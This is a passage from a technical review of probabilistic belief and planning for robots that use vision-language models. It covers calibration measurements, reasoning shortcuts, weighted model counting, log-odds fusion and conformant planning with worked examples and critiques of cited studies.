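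Wu and Yu also use the ECE to bound how many extra looks a robot needs, but their formula gives fewer looks when calibration is worse, the opposite of what they conclude. They assume that each look removes a fixed share of the uncertainty, for example 30%. Reducing the uncertainty from 0.5 to below 0.3 then takes two looks. To allow for miscalibration, they add the ECE to the target, which raises it to 0.373, so one look is enough. Subtracting the ECE would be more cautious and would require three looks.

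For VLMs, the best evidence concerns whole symbolic states. Azran and Keren gathered the most likely states for each image until together they had at least 90% of the probability. If the probabilities were right, the true state would be in at least 90% of these sets. The table shows how often it was:

| Model | Stacked blocks | Groceries | Simulated household |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93% | 81% | 84% |
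| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65% | 65% | 84% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 81% | 69% | 88% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89% | 81% | 89% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 95% | 81% | 89% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 44% | 86% | 80% |

These results were measured after Platt scaling, so they show the error that remained after recalibration. Azran and Keren fitted one curve per domain for all predicates, which can't correct both overconfidence on one predicate and underconfidence on another. Their calculation also treats errors on different predicates as independent, so poor calibration may not explain the whole shortfall.

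Larger models weren't reliably better calibrated. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did worse than the 8-billion one on blocks and groceries, and slightly worse in the household. Gemma 4 E4B matched or beat the larger Gemma 4 31B everywhere, but the larger model was far more informative. On groceries, both Gemma models reached 81%, but the larger model's sets contained about 24 states and the smaller model's about 1,100.

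A model can be overconfident in one setting and underconfident in another. In an earlier run with GPT-4.1, sets of possible states to which the model assigned an average probability of 60% contained the true state in only 41% of grocery images. In the simulated household, sets assigned 59% contained it 68% of the time. A correction that lowers the model's confidence about groceries would therefore make the household estimates worse. Engineers would have to measure calibration again for newer models.

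### Estimating success from a policy's internal features

Vision-language-action models may not produce a "Yes" or "No" whose probability can be read. Some choose movements as tokens, which have probabilities, but many newer ones generate continuous motion without token probabilities. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the policy's internal features to estimate the chance that a task will succeed.

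The method leaves the policy unchanged and trains a small extra network on recordings of successful attempts. At each step, the network combines the policy's features for the image and the instruction with the state of the robot's arm and gripper. It also accounts for how far the task has progressed, because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but a bad sign once the robot should be holding something.

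The extra network measures how familiar the situation is. Huang and colleagues assign each recorded step a list of coin flips, written as +1s and −1s, and train the network to predict that list. If a situation occurs only once, the network can memorise its list. If it occurs $n$ times with different lists, the best prediction is their average, in which most of the flips cancel out. The expected squared value of each number in the prediction is $1/n$, or 1 for a situation seen once and 0.01 for one seen 100 times. A large output therefore means an unfamiliar situation. The method takes the average or maximum of the outputs so far. Platt scaling, the only stage that needs examples of failure, then turns the result into a probability of success.

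Familiarity is an indirect measure of success. A robot that picks up a cup in an unusual but perfectly good way will get a low score. Even so, the method ranked attempts well on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. These are the results for a policy called π0.5, estimated while it was working:

| Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC for failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict the average success rate | 0.017 | 0.094 | 0.500 |
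| Logistic regression on the same policy's features | 0.056 | 0.072 | 0.731 |
| VLAConf | 0.062 | 0.068 | 0.876 |

The constant prediction has the best ECE but can't identify any failures. With another policy, OpenVLA-OFT, the rival method ConfidenceVLA averaged token probabilities over rephrased instructions. It had a much lower ECE than VLAConf (0.028 versus 0.119) but a worse Brier score (0.165 versus 0.107). Platt scaling had moved most of ConfidenceVLA's scores close to the average success rate. ConfidenceVLA also took 713 milliseconds per estimate, compared with 65 for VLAConf.

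Huang and colleagues then used the scores to decide when an expert policy should briefly take over. The success rate over 300 simulated attempts rose from 88.7% to 94.7% with help in 10% of them. With random help in 9% of attempts, it was 89.7%. However, the method chose which attempts to help after seeing each one in full, which a working robot can't do. Increasing help to 30% of attempts lowered the success rate to 92.0%, below the 94.0% achieved by stepping in at a fixed time in 27.3% of attempts.

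The Brier scores from the physical robot don't establish Huang and colleagues' claim that the signal "remains informative" there. Over 151 attempts, the scores were 0.053 for placing a cup, 0.155 for putting a toy duck in a cooker and 0.271 for folding a towel. Always predicting each task's final success rate would have scored better, at 0.038, 0.153 and 0.25. That comparison is a little unfair because nobody knows those rates in advance, but even predicting 50% every time would have beaten the towel score.

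### Right answers from wrong facts

All these checks need labels for what the model predicts. Labels for individual predicates are expensive, so engineers often train neuro-symbolic systems only on the final answer. A network can then learn the wrong facts and still get every final answer right. This error is called a reasoning shortcut.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) gives the example of a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network reports which of them it sees, and a logical rule turns the report into "stop" or "go". If the training data label only the correct action, a network that confuses pedestrians with red lights still gets every action right. Let $\beta$ be the rule that turns a list of facts $c$ into an answer. A shortcut is a relabelling $\alpha$ that changes the facts but not the answer, so that $\beta(\alpha(c)) = \beta(c)$. The confusion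 becomes dangerous when someone reuses the network with another rule. For example, an ambulance that may pass red lights would drive at pedestrians because the network reports them as red lights.

A robot could learn the same kind of error from its own failures. If placing milk fails when the fridge is closed or the shelf is blocked, a network that learns only from failed placements may mix up the two causes. The grocery robot's VLM is less prone to this error because it didn't learn its predicates from the outcomes of a single rule.

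More training data of the same kind may not help. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* presents a theorem for networks flexible enough to learn any mapping from images to facts. Such a network can have zero error on the answers and an unlimited loss on the facts, unless each answer in the training data fits only one combination of facts. If the car example also includes a green light, the three facts have eight possible combinations. The answer "go" fits one of them, and "stop" fits the other seven.

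Training can also make a model assign high confidence to the wrong facts. Suppose the car should stop, but the training data give no reason to call the obstacle a pedestrian rather than a red light. The sensible estimate is 50% for each, with exactly one present. But many systems predict each fact independently, which leaves a 25% chance that neither is present. The system then gives "stop" only 75%, and training penalises it for the missing 25%. Giving either label 100% avoids the penalty, even if that label is wrong. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) describes this outcome as committing to one reading with no evidence to prefer it. Recalibrating the "stop" probability can't reveal the problem, because "stop" is correct every time.

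One remedy is to change the training task so that the shortcut no longer works. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. If the car must also sound its horn for pedestrians but not for red lights, swapping the two produces wrong answers. The network's design also matters. If the same network reads each handwritten digit separately and learns only from sums, it must read two images of the same digit as 4s when their sum is 8. For this task, small errors in the sums provably imply small errors in the digits. The proof fails if the task is to say whether two binary digits differ, because swapping every 0 and 1 leaves all the answers unchanged.

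Other methods leave the facts ambiguous and try to make the confidence reflect that. BEARS trains an ensemble of networks that are meant to find different shortcuts. If one network detects only a pedestrian and another only a red light, averaging them gives 50% for each, while both networks still output "stop". Another approach replaces the independent predictions with a joint distribution, which can represent "a pedestrian or a red light, but not both". *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) instead uses prototypes, which are representative examples of each concept, to steer the network towards the intended meaning.

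*Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal prediction to replace a single confident answer with a set of plausible ones. In tests on eight image and text datasets, the sets usually contained the true answer and stayed reasonably small, even when some of the logical rules were wrong or incomplete. The method needs labelled facts for calibration, though not for training. If a set contains both "pedestrian" and "red light", the user can see that the network can't tell them apart, but the method doesn't improve the network's ability to do so.

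## How is a probability computed for a whole symbolic state?

A VLM gives each predicate its own probability, but a plan usually depends on several predicates. Even perfectly calibrated individual probabilities don't determine how often all the answers are correct, because that also depends on whether errors tend to occur together.

### Multiplying the predicates

The simplest method assumes that errors on different predicates are independent. Azran and Keren store one probability per predicate, which they call a factored belief, and multiply the probabilities to get that of a symbolic state $s$:

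$$\tilde{\beta}(s) = \prod_{f} \beta_f^{\,s(f)}\,(1-\beta_f)^{1-s(f)}$$

Here $\beta_f$ is the probability that predicate $f$ is true, and $s(f)$ is 1 if $f$ is true in the state and 0 if not. Each predicate contributes $\beta_f$ if it is true in the state and $1-\beta_f$ if it is false. With thirty predicates, this requires thirty probabilities instead of one for each of the more than a billion possible states.

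If ten predicates are each right with probability 0.95 and their errors are independent, all ten are right with probability $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$. Without independence, the probability can be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.95. It is 0.95 if the ten predicates are always wrong together, for example because a bad pose estimate causes all the errors. It is 0.50 if no two predicates are ever wrong at the same time, because the ten separate 5% chances of error then add up to 50%. Calibration tests on single predicates can't distinguish these cases, since each predicate is right 95% of the time in all of them.

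Real errors usually fall in between. Suppose glare affects one image in ten, and each predicate is right 98% of the time without glare and 68% of the time with it. Each predicate is then right 95% of the time overall, but all ten are right in 74% of images. Assuming independence gives 60%, which is too low.

### Ruling out impossible states

Some combinations of predicates make no sense. If a VLM gives "the milk is on the counter" a probability of 0.8 and "the milk is in the fridge" 0.3, multiplication gives a 24% chance that the milk is in both places. The remedy is to set the probability of every impossible state to zero and divide the others by their total, $Z$:

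$$\beta(s) = \frac{\tilde{\beta}(s)}{Z} \ \text{ if } s \text{ is allowed, and } 0 \text{ otherwise}, \qquad Z = \sum_{s \text{ allowed}} \tilde{\beta}(s)$$

With the rule "at most one place", $Z$ is 0.76:

| On the counter | In the fridge | Product | After the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 0.56 | 0.737 |
| no | yes | 0.06 | 0.079 |
| no | no | 0.14 | 0.184 |
| yes | yes | 0.24 | 0 |

The new belief is no longer independent, because finding the milk on the counter now rules out the fridge.

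This calculation can also make good probabilities worse. Suppose a carton must be in exactly one of the two places, and a VLM gives calibrated probabilities of 80% for the counter and 20% for the fridge. These already sum to 100%, as the rule requires. Multiplying gives 0.64 for "counter only" and 0.04 for "fridge only", which rescale to 94% and 6%. The probability for the counter rises without new evidence because the method treats one judgement, expressed as answers to two questions, as two independent pieces of evidence.

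The rules can also be wrong. Azran and Keren extract them automatically with Fast Downward in two of their three test domains, but in ALFWorld the program found no useful ones, so they wrote some by hand. The obvious rule that an object is in only one place would have been wrong there, because ALFWorld can record a pan as being on several stove burners at once. If a hard rule excludes the true state, that state gets a probability of zero, and multiplying by later evidence cannot raise it. But in the stacked-blocks task, a fuller set of correct rules raised the share of successful plans from 16.2% to 32.6%.

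### Weighted model counting

In logic, a model of a formula is an assignment of true and false that satisfies it. The total $Z$ adds up the probabilities of all the models of the rules, so computer scientists call it a weighted model count. The probability of any statement $q$, given rules $C$, is a ratio of two such counts:

$$P(q \mid C) = \frac{\text{WMC}(q \wedge C)}{\text{WMC}(C)}$$

ProbLog, a probabilistic logic programming language, uses this kind of sum to answer questions about a program. For the grocery robot's two shelves, a program could be:

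```
0.60::clear(top_shelf).
0.95::clear(bottom_shelf).
can_store(milk) :- clear(top_shelf).
can_store(milk) :- clear(bottom_shelf).
```

The first two lines are random facts, and the last two are rules that hold with certainty. can_store(milk) is true in three of the four possible states, whose probabilities add up to 0.98. DeepProbLog replaces the fixed numbers with the outputs of a neural network. The answer is a sum of products of those outputs, so training can calculate how a small change in each output would affect the answer and adjust the network using labels for the answer alone. Reasoning shortcuts arise because the labels cover only the answer.

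In *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, Faronius and Dos Martires (2025) trace this design to a principle that dates back to Laplace: a probabilistic model consists of independent random choices and a deterministic system. Predicates derived from independent choices can still depend on each other. For example, a programmer could add "there is glare" as a random fact and write rules that make all ten readings depend on it.

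Adding up the states one by one soon becomes impractical, so programs often compile the rules into an arithmetic circuit, a fixed arrangement of additions and multiplications. For the milk, the circuit can split on whether the carton is on the counter. If it is, the fridge predicate must be false, and if it isn't, the fridge predicate can take either value:

$$Z = 0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times (0.3 + 0.7) = 0.76$$

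The two branches can't both be true, so adding their probabilities counts no state twice. Each multiplication combines different predicates, so if the predictions are independent, the program can insert each probability where its predicate occurs. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) uses the same properties in a proof about combining a network's predictions with prior knowledge. Engineers assume independence in large part because it makes the calculation this simple.

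Evaluating a circuit takes time proportional to its size, but its size can grow exponentially with the size of the rule set. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that exact weighted model counting is #P-hard. It is therefore at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula, for which nobody knows an efficient general method.

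Many robot problems are easier than the worst case. If the rules form separate "at most one" groups, a program can calculate the probability that each group has zero or one true predicate and then multiply the results, which takes time proportional to the number of predicates. Multiplying can give the wrong answer when groups overlap. Azran and Keren give an example with three predicates, each with a 50% chance of being true, where the first and second can't both be true and neither can the second and third. Each rule holds with probability 3/4, so multiplying gives 9/16, but the correct answer is 5/8.

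When the exact count takes too much computation, Azran and Keren use a value of $Z$ that is too large. This understates the probability of every allowed state but doesn't change the ranking of the states. Using the exact count changed planning success by at most 0.7 percentage points, so the approximation makes little difference to a planner that only needs the most likely states. But a robot that must know whether a risk is below 1% needs an accurate probability. Marra and colleagues describe "anytime" methods that would suit such a robot. These methods keep narrowing a guaranteed upper and lower bound on the count until time runs out or the bounds are close enough.

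### Soft dependence between predicates

A rule such as "at most one place" is all or nothing. A Markov random field can also represent weaker links, by multiplying in factors that make some combinations more or less likely:

$$P(s) = \frac{1}{Z} \prod_{k} \phi_k(s)$$

Each factor $\phi_k$ depends on a few predicates. A factor of zero forbids a combination, so hard rules are a special case. Suppose people tend to fill both shelves of a fridge or neither, and a designer doubles the weight of the states in which the two shelves match. The grocery robot's probability that both are clear rises from 57% to 72%. Its probability that the top shelf is clear also rises, from 60% to 74%, although the factor only describes how the shelves relate. If the 60% was already calibrated, adding the factor makes it miscalibrated, so the designer should fit the factors and the single-predicate probabilities together.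 Markov logic builds such fields from weighted general rules, so one rule can cover every pair of shelves.

Wu and Yu use a Markov random field for their simulated tabletops, with links for exclusion, implication and correlation. They measure the robot's total uncertainty as

$$U = \sum_i H(X_i \mid X_{\mathcal{N}(i)})$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and $X_{\mathcal{N}(i)}$ are the predicates linked to predicate $X_i$. They say that this gives tighter bounds than assuming independence, but it can badly understate the uncertainty. If a bowl is in one of two cabinets with a 50% chance each, knowing either predicate settles the other. Both terms are then zero, and so is $U$, although the robot has no idea which cabinet to open. The correct joint entropy is one bit. A robot that kept looking until $U$ was small would never start.

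Soft rules can also correct a neural network's predictions of what an action will do. In Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling*, a language model gives each candidate next state a probability $p_i$, and a set of short Python rules gives it a score $E_i$. The system picks the candidate with the highest value of

$$\tilde{p}_i = p_i\, e^{\gamma E_i}$$

A bad score never makes a candidate impossible, which protects against a faulty rule. But $\gamma$ grows with the gap between the most and least likely candidates, and a score of −1 always puts a candidate below all those with a score of zero. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science, the rules raised the accuracy of a fine-tuned one-billion-parameter Llama model from 61.7% to 68.3%. The scores only rank the candidates, so they would need calibration before a planner could treat them as probabilities.

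### How actions change a belief

Once the robot starts to move, it has to update its belief in two steps. It first predicts what its action $a$ will have done, and then corrects the prediction with a new observation $o$:

$$b'(s') = \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s), \qquad b_{\text{new}}(s') \propto P(o \mid s')\, b'(s')$$

The first formula adds up the probabilities of all the ways of arriving in state $s'$. The second gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

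Suppose the robot believes with probability 0.95 that the precondition for grasping the carton holds. If the grasp works 90% of the time when the precondition holds and never otherwise, the robot will hold the carton with probability $0.95 \times 0.9 = 0.855$. If errors are independent and the robot neither checks nor retries, five such steps in a row will all succeed with probability $0.855^5 \approx 0.46$.

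Checking with a sensor improves the estimate considerably. Suppose a gripper sensor reads "holding" 95% of the time when the carton is there and 10% of the time when it isn't. A reading of "holding" raises the belief that the carton is there from 85.5% to 98%, while a reading of "empty" lowers it to 25%.

A failed grasp is also evidence that the precondition did not hold. If the robot knows for certain that the first attempt failed and left everything else unchanged, the probability that the precondition held falls from 95% to 66%. A second attempt then succeeds with probability 59%. A program that assumed an 85.5% chance of success for every attempt would overestimate the chance that a retry succeeds, when looking at the carton again might be better.

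Ordinary STRIPS actions cannot represent a 90% chance of success, though probabilistic extensions of PDDL can. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* uses ordinary symbolic actions, which always succeed, although the motion skills that carry them out may fail because of a collision or an unreachable pose. The belief therefore covers uncertainty about what the robot has seen but not about whether its actions will succeed. The system handles failed actions by taking new images and replanning.

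### Combining several views

The same system combines successive images by adding log-odds. For a predicate with belief $\beta$ and a new VLM probability $p$, the rule is

$$\text{logit}(\beta) \leftarrow \text{logit}(\beta) + \text{logit}(p), \qquad \text{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If a robot starts at 50% and two views each give 80%, it multiplies odds of 4 to 1 by 4 to 1 and gets 16 to 1, or 94%. A view that gives 50% changes nothing, which is correct when the image doesn't show the shelf.

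This is correct only if each view adds independent evidence. Two frames taken a tenth of a second apart from the same position show the same glare and the same bag, so the second frame adds almost nothing, but the rule counts it in full. Ten near-identical frames at 60% would raise the grocery robot's belief in clear(top-shelf) to 98%, even though the jar is still hidden behind the bag. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* does not give such repeated frames less weight. Designers can reduce the problem by adding a view only after the camera has moved, or by multiplying each new view's log-odds by a weight below one.

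The rule also assumes that the VLM's probability doesn't include a base rate, but a calibrated probability does. If 90% of shelves in a building are clear, an image that yields a calibrated 80% is evidence against the shelf being clear, because it lowers the estimate. Two such independent images should bring the belief down to 64%, but adding their log-odds to a starting belief of 50% gives 94%. To correct this, the robot should start at the base rate and subtract the base rate's log-odds from those of each new view before adding them.

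*Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* proves that enough views of an unchanging scene will lead to a plan that works from the true state. The proof requires a "weakly calibrated" VLM, which in every view of a visible predicate gives the correct truth value a higher probability than the incorrect one, by at least some fixed margin. Despite its name, this is a strong assumption, because it implies that the VLM's likelier answer about anything it can see is always right. A VLM that reads a glass jar as empty space from one angle breaks the assumption, and more pictures from that angle make the robot more confident in the wrong answer.

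Scenes also change. Suppose a clear shelf has a 1% chance per minute of someone putting something on it, and nobody clears it again. A 99.9% belief that the shelf is clear should then fall to about 74% after half an hour without another observation. The prediction step can include this decay, but adding log-odds alone can't, so after fifty consistent views it would take about fifty contrary ones to reverse the robot's belief.

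### Beliefs made of samples

A particle filter stores the belief as a list of complete states, called particles, rather than as a formula. It uses the share of particles in which a predicate is true as that predicate's probability. For the grasp, a filter with 1,000 particles would start with about 950 in which the precondition holds. It would simulate the grasp in each one, leaving about 855 in which the robot holds the carton. After a gripper sensor reading, the filter weights each particle by how likely that reading would be in that state, then draws a new list in proportion to the weights.

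Each particle is a complete state, so particles capture the dependence between predicates. If the simulation never puts the milk in two places, no particle will have it in two places. However, a state with a probability of one in a thousand has a 37% chance of being absent from 1,000 random particles, and reweighting can't add a missing state. This matters when the rare state is the one with the glass jar. Particle filters also don't fix the problem of near-identical views, because they multiply in the evidence from each frame just as the log-odds rule does.

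### What the independence assumption costs

Azran and Keren directly tested how much error the independence assumption adds to a robot's belief. They took GPT-4.1's calibrated probabilities and simulated a shared disturbance, such as bad lighting, that pushed a group of predicates towards the wrong answer together. Their method received the correct average probability for each predicate, so the independence assumption was the only new source of error. They then built sets of likely states that together held 90% of the probability, as in their calibration test.

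These sets became up to 4.6 times as large as necessary, but they still contained the true state in 84–98% of cases, while the single most likely state was correct in as few as 3.8%. On average, the probability assigned to a set was within 4.4 percentage points of the correct figure, although in the worst household condition only 27% of the sets actually had the intended 90% probability. For this kind of planning, then, assuming independence mostly adds computation. The test used one artificial disturbance at a time, and nobody has measured how strongly the errors of current VLMs are correlated on a real robot.

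The harm from assuming independence during training is more controversial. In the example of the pedestrian and the red light, predicting each fact independently led training to reward unfounded certainty. In *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024) prove that something similar happens for logical rules in general. In their example, a network must learn that a traffic light is never red and green at once. Independent predictions satisfy this rule with probability $1 - p_{\text{red}}\,p_{\text{green}}$, which reaches 1 only if the network is certain that the red light is off or certain that the green light is off.

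Faronius and Dos Martires reply that this training used only examples that obey the rule. They trained two independent networks in DeepProbLog on examples that obey the rule and examples that break it, using pictures of handwritten digits as the lights, and saw no such bias. A single network that predicted all four combinations jointly did become biased, giving most of the probability to one permitted combination regardless of the picture.

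van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, answer that the negative examples had made the task too easy, because they left only one consistent way to read the digits. They chose a task where two readings fit equally well, namely deciding whether two binary digits differ. All 20 training runs learned to give the right answer, but 11 of them had swapped the 0s and 1s. No independent network can give each reading 50% and still answer correctly. A joint network did so, though only after a change to the training objective.

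Both sides accept that languages like DeepProbLog can represent dependence if the programmer adds shared causes. Marra and colleagues rightly conclude that independence is a modelling choice and not a limit of the field, but van Krieken and colleagues observe that the programs in common benchmarks usually don't include shared causes.

Hidden objects are the most important case for a robot, because even a perfect observer's beliefs about them would depend on each other. If a bowl must be in one of two closed cabinets, independent predictions of 50% for each cabinet give some probability to the bowl being in both or in neither. Adding the rule that it is in exactly one cabinet fully corrects this, giving 50% to each. Rules can't correct for dependence that nobody has written down, such as glare affecting ten readings at once.

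van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, propose learning the dependence instead. Their network starts with every predicate masked and fills in a few at a time, taking into account the image and the values it has already chosen. If it first decides that the bowl is in the left cabinet, it can then rule out the right one. Predictions are independent only within a single step, so the method can reuse existing techniques for independent predicates. It also avoids the need to compile a matching pair of circuits for the program and the probabilities, which is difficult for large problems. According to *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, it equals or beats the BEARS ensemble on calibration and on recognising concepts in unfamiliar data, with one network instead of several. The tests included visual path planning and rule-based driving. The network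 produces sampled states, so a robot would have to run it many times to estimate a small probability, and filling in two linked predicates in the same step can still put the bowl in both cabinets.

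## How does a robot plan when several symbolic states are possible?

The grocery robot's belief contains four states, and no action is right in all of them. The robot can plan from the most likely state and replan if something goes wrong, or find one plan that works in several states. It can also plan over the whole belief, or look behind the bag before choosing a shelf.

| Approach | What the grocery robot does | Main cost |
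|---|---|---|
| Plan from the likeliest state, then replan | Puts the milk on the top shelf | Hits something 40% of the time |
| Find a conformant plan for a set of states | Puts the milk on the bottom shelf | Sometimes no plan works in the whole set |
| Plan over the whole belief | Compares both shelves and a second look | The number of possible futures grows exponentially |
| Gather information first | Looks behind the bag | Looking takes time, and the new view may mislead |

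### Planning from the likeliest state

This approach needs the least computation, because the robot only runs an ordinary planner on one state. The robot acts, takes a new picture, and plans again if the picture doesn't match what it expected. This is good enough when mistakes are easy to notice and undo. For example, a robot that wrongly believes it is holding a book will drive to the bookshelf, discover the mistake and drive back, losing about a minute.

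But replanning can't undo some mistakes, such as breaking a jar. It also doesn't help if every new picture leads to the same wrong state, as with the robot that keeps driving to a bowl hidden in a cabinet. Some robots send their planning problems to a remote computer, so they can replan only while connected to it.

### One plan for several states

A conformant plan is a fixed sequence of actions that reaches the goal from every state in a belief set. The grocery robot's two most likely states are "both shelves clear" (57%) and "only the bottom shelf clear" (38%). Putting the milk on the bottom shelf works in both, so the plan has at least a 95% chance of success if these probabilities are accurate.

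Requiring more certainty can leave the robot with no plan. To reach 98%, the belief set must also include the 3% state in which only the top shelf is clear. No shelf is clear in all three states, so the planner finds no plan, even though the 95% plan is still available.

Conformant plans can look odd. Suppose a robot has to put a book on a shelf and doesn't know whether it is already holding the book. This plan works either way:

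```
navigate-to(shelf)
place-on(book, shelf)
navigate-to(book)
grasp(book)
navigate-to(shelf)
place-on(book, shelf)
```

If the robot was holding the book all along, it puts the book on the shelf, takes it off and puts it back. If it wasn't, the first `place-on` does nothing. The planner can use `place-on` in both cases because the book moving to the shelf is a conditional effect, one that happens only if a condition holds (here, that the robot is holding the book).

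Designers have to be careful with conditional effects. If clear(top-shelf) is a precondition for placing the milk there, a conformant planner won't use the top shelf unless it is clear in every state in the set. If the designer instead makes it the condition of an effect, placing milk on a blocked shelf is harmless in the model. The planner may then try the top shelf first and the bottom shelf second. That plan reaches the goal in the model, but if the top shelf is blocked, the real robot will break the jar.

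The search is also harder than ordinary planning because the planner must track sets of states. Three predicates allow 8 states but 255 non-empty sets of states. With ten predicates, the number of sets has 309 digits. Planners avoid listing them all, but in the worst case their running time still grows exponentially.

### How PRaVaSS chooses the states

A belief set should be small enough to plan for but still likely to contain the true state. Azran and Keren build such sets with PRaVaSS (Probability-Ranked Valid State Search), an algorithm that finds the smallest set of valid states whose total probability under the robot's belief reaches a chosen threshold.

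Take the carton of milk that a VLM places on the counter with probability 0.8 and in the fridge with probability 0.3. The rule that it can't be in both places gave a belief of 0.737 for "counter only", 0.184 for "neither" and 0.079 for "fridge only". If the designer asks for a share of 0.9, the search goes as follows:

1. PRaVaSS gives each predicate its likelier value, which produces "counter only". This state obeys the rule, so it joins the set, which now holds 0.737.
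2. It flips each predicate in turn and puts the resulting states in a queue, ranked by their probabilities before the rule: "both" (0.24) and "neither" (0.14).
3. It takes "both" from the queue. This state breaks the rule, so PRaVaSS leaves it out of the set, but still flips its predicates. That adds "fridge only" (0.06) to the queue.
4. It takes "neither", which is valid. The set now holds 0.921, so the search stops.

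The first two valid states are enough, and the robot plans without considering that the milk may be in the fridge.

PRaVaSS has to continue through invalid states because they may be the only route to valid ones. For example, if the milk had to be in exactly one place, changing the state from "counter only" to "fridge only" one flip at a time would mean passing through the invalid state "both" or "neither".

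The ranking is correct because the search starts with the more likely value of every predicate, and flipping a predicate to its less likely value can't raise the state's probability. A state that the search hasn't reached yet therefore can't be more probable than the best state in the queue. Dividing by the total probability of the valid states doesn't change their order.

Without rules, the running time is at most proportional to $nk\log(nk)$, where $n$ is the number of predicates and $k$ is the number of states in the final set. With rules, the search may have to pass through exponentially many invalid states, but this rarely happened in the tests. Given ten seconds per case and a share of 0.99, PRaVaSS finished 96.7% of 3,800 cases and handled up to 34 predicates, while listing every state worked only up to 24.

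A simpler method treats every doubtful predicate as unknown and includes both of its values, so each one doubles the number of states in the set. In the grocery task, with a target share of 0.95 for both methods, its sets averaged about 395,000 states, compared with 64 for PRaVaSS. The larger sets contained the true state slightly less often (82% versus 85%).

The guarantee concerns the robot's belief, which may be wrong. With GPT-4.1 and required shares of probability between 0.9 and 0.99, the sets' average probability under the belief differed by up to 0.11 from the fraction of sets that contained the true state. A designer who asks for 90% may therefore get about 80%. Correlated errors also make the sets larger. In the simulated test of a shared disturbance, the median grocery set grew from 22 states to 88 when the disturbance affected half the images, so a conformant planner would have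 to find a plan that works from four times as many states.

### Does planning for a set work better?

Azran and Keren tested plans on 1,200 tasks in Blocksworld, where the robot stacks blocks, and 600 grocery tasks. They ranked the states with PRaVaSS and used binary search to find the longest list of top-ranked states for which a planner could find a plan, rather than fixing the share of belief in advance. Binary search works here because any plan for a longer list also works for a shorter one.

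With GPT-4.1, this method succeeded in 32.6% of Blocksworld tasks, compared with 16.7% when the robot planned from the most likely state. It succeeded in 80.0% of the grocery tasks, compared with 70.7%.

The most likely state was the true state in 79% of Blocksworld images, and plans from the true state always worked. Planning from the most likely state should therefore have succeeded at least 79% of the time, but this baseline succeeded only 16.7% of the time. The gap remains unexplained, so the grocery comparison is more trustworthy.

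Azran and Keren repeated the test with five open-weight models:

| Model | Blocksworld, likeliest state | Blocksworld, belief set | Groceries, likeliest state | Groceries, belief set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 18.3% | 37.8% | 31.0% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.3% | 55.4% | 33.7% | 65.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 35.0% | 84.1% | 66.2% | 80.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 17.6% | 32.2% | 11.5% | 10.3% |
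| Gemma 4 E2B | 24.8% | 42.8% | 10.2% | 10.2% |

Belief sets helped most in the grocery tasks when the VLM was often wrong but still gave the truth a reasonable probability. They didn't help with the two smallest Gemma models, whose probabilities were so uninformative that too many other states remained possible besides the true one. With Gemma 4 E4B, the planner ran out of time in 52% of tasks.

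The probability of the belief set can also serve as a confidence score for the plan. Across groups of Blocksworld tasks of similar difficulty, this score had a correlation of 0.87 with the success rate. The correlation doesn't show that the score can distinguish good plans from bad ones within a group, because a score that only reflected each group's difficulty would also correlate well.

### Conformant planning in a simulated household

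RoVLaP, the system in *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding*, uses the same kind of belief set while the robot is moving. It updates the belief after every action and replans if the next action's preconditions fail in at least one state of the set, the set's probability falls below the chosen threshold, or the plan ends without reaching the goal. If no plan exists for the whole set, it searches for the highest threshold at which a plan exists.

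The tests used GPT-4.1 and household tasks such as sorting books and packing food. One baseline, deterministic grounding, turned the VLM's answers into a single state and passed it to a planner. The other had the VLM write the plan directly.

| Difficulty | RoVLaP | Deterministic grounding | Plan written by the VLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 86.7% | 40.0% | 20.0% |
| Medium | 57.1% | 21.4% | 7.1% |
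| Hard | 66.7% | 0% | 33.3% |

The study reports percentages without trial counts. The smallest counts that fit are 15 simple, 14 medium and 9 hard trials, with RoVLaP succeeding in 13, 8 and 6. That would be 27 successes in 38 trials, compared with 9 for deterministic grounding. The overall difference is large, but with only 9 hard trials, one more failure would have lowered RoVLaP's score on hard tasks by 11 percentage points. "Hard" only means that a task takes more steps, which may be why RoVLaP did better on hard tasks than on medium ones.

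Conformant planning probably explains only part of the improvement. On simple tasks, RoVLaP's first plan was valid more often than the first plan from deterministic grounding (66.7% versus 40.0%), but the two methods tied on medium tasks (50.0%) and hard tasks (22.2%). RoVLaP's advantage on medium and hard tasks must have come later, when it combined several views into one belief and planned again. It also called the planner about 1.9 times per hard task, compared with 10.3 for deterministic grounding.

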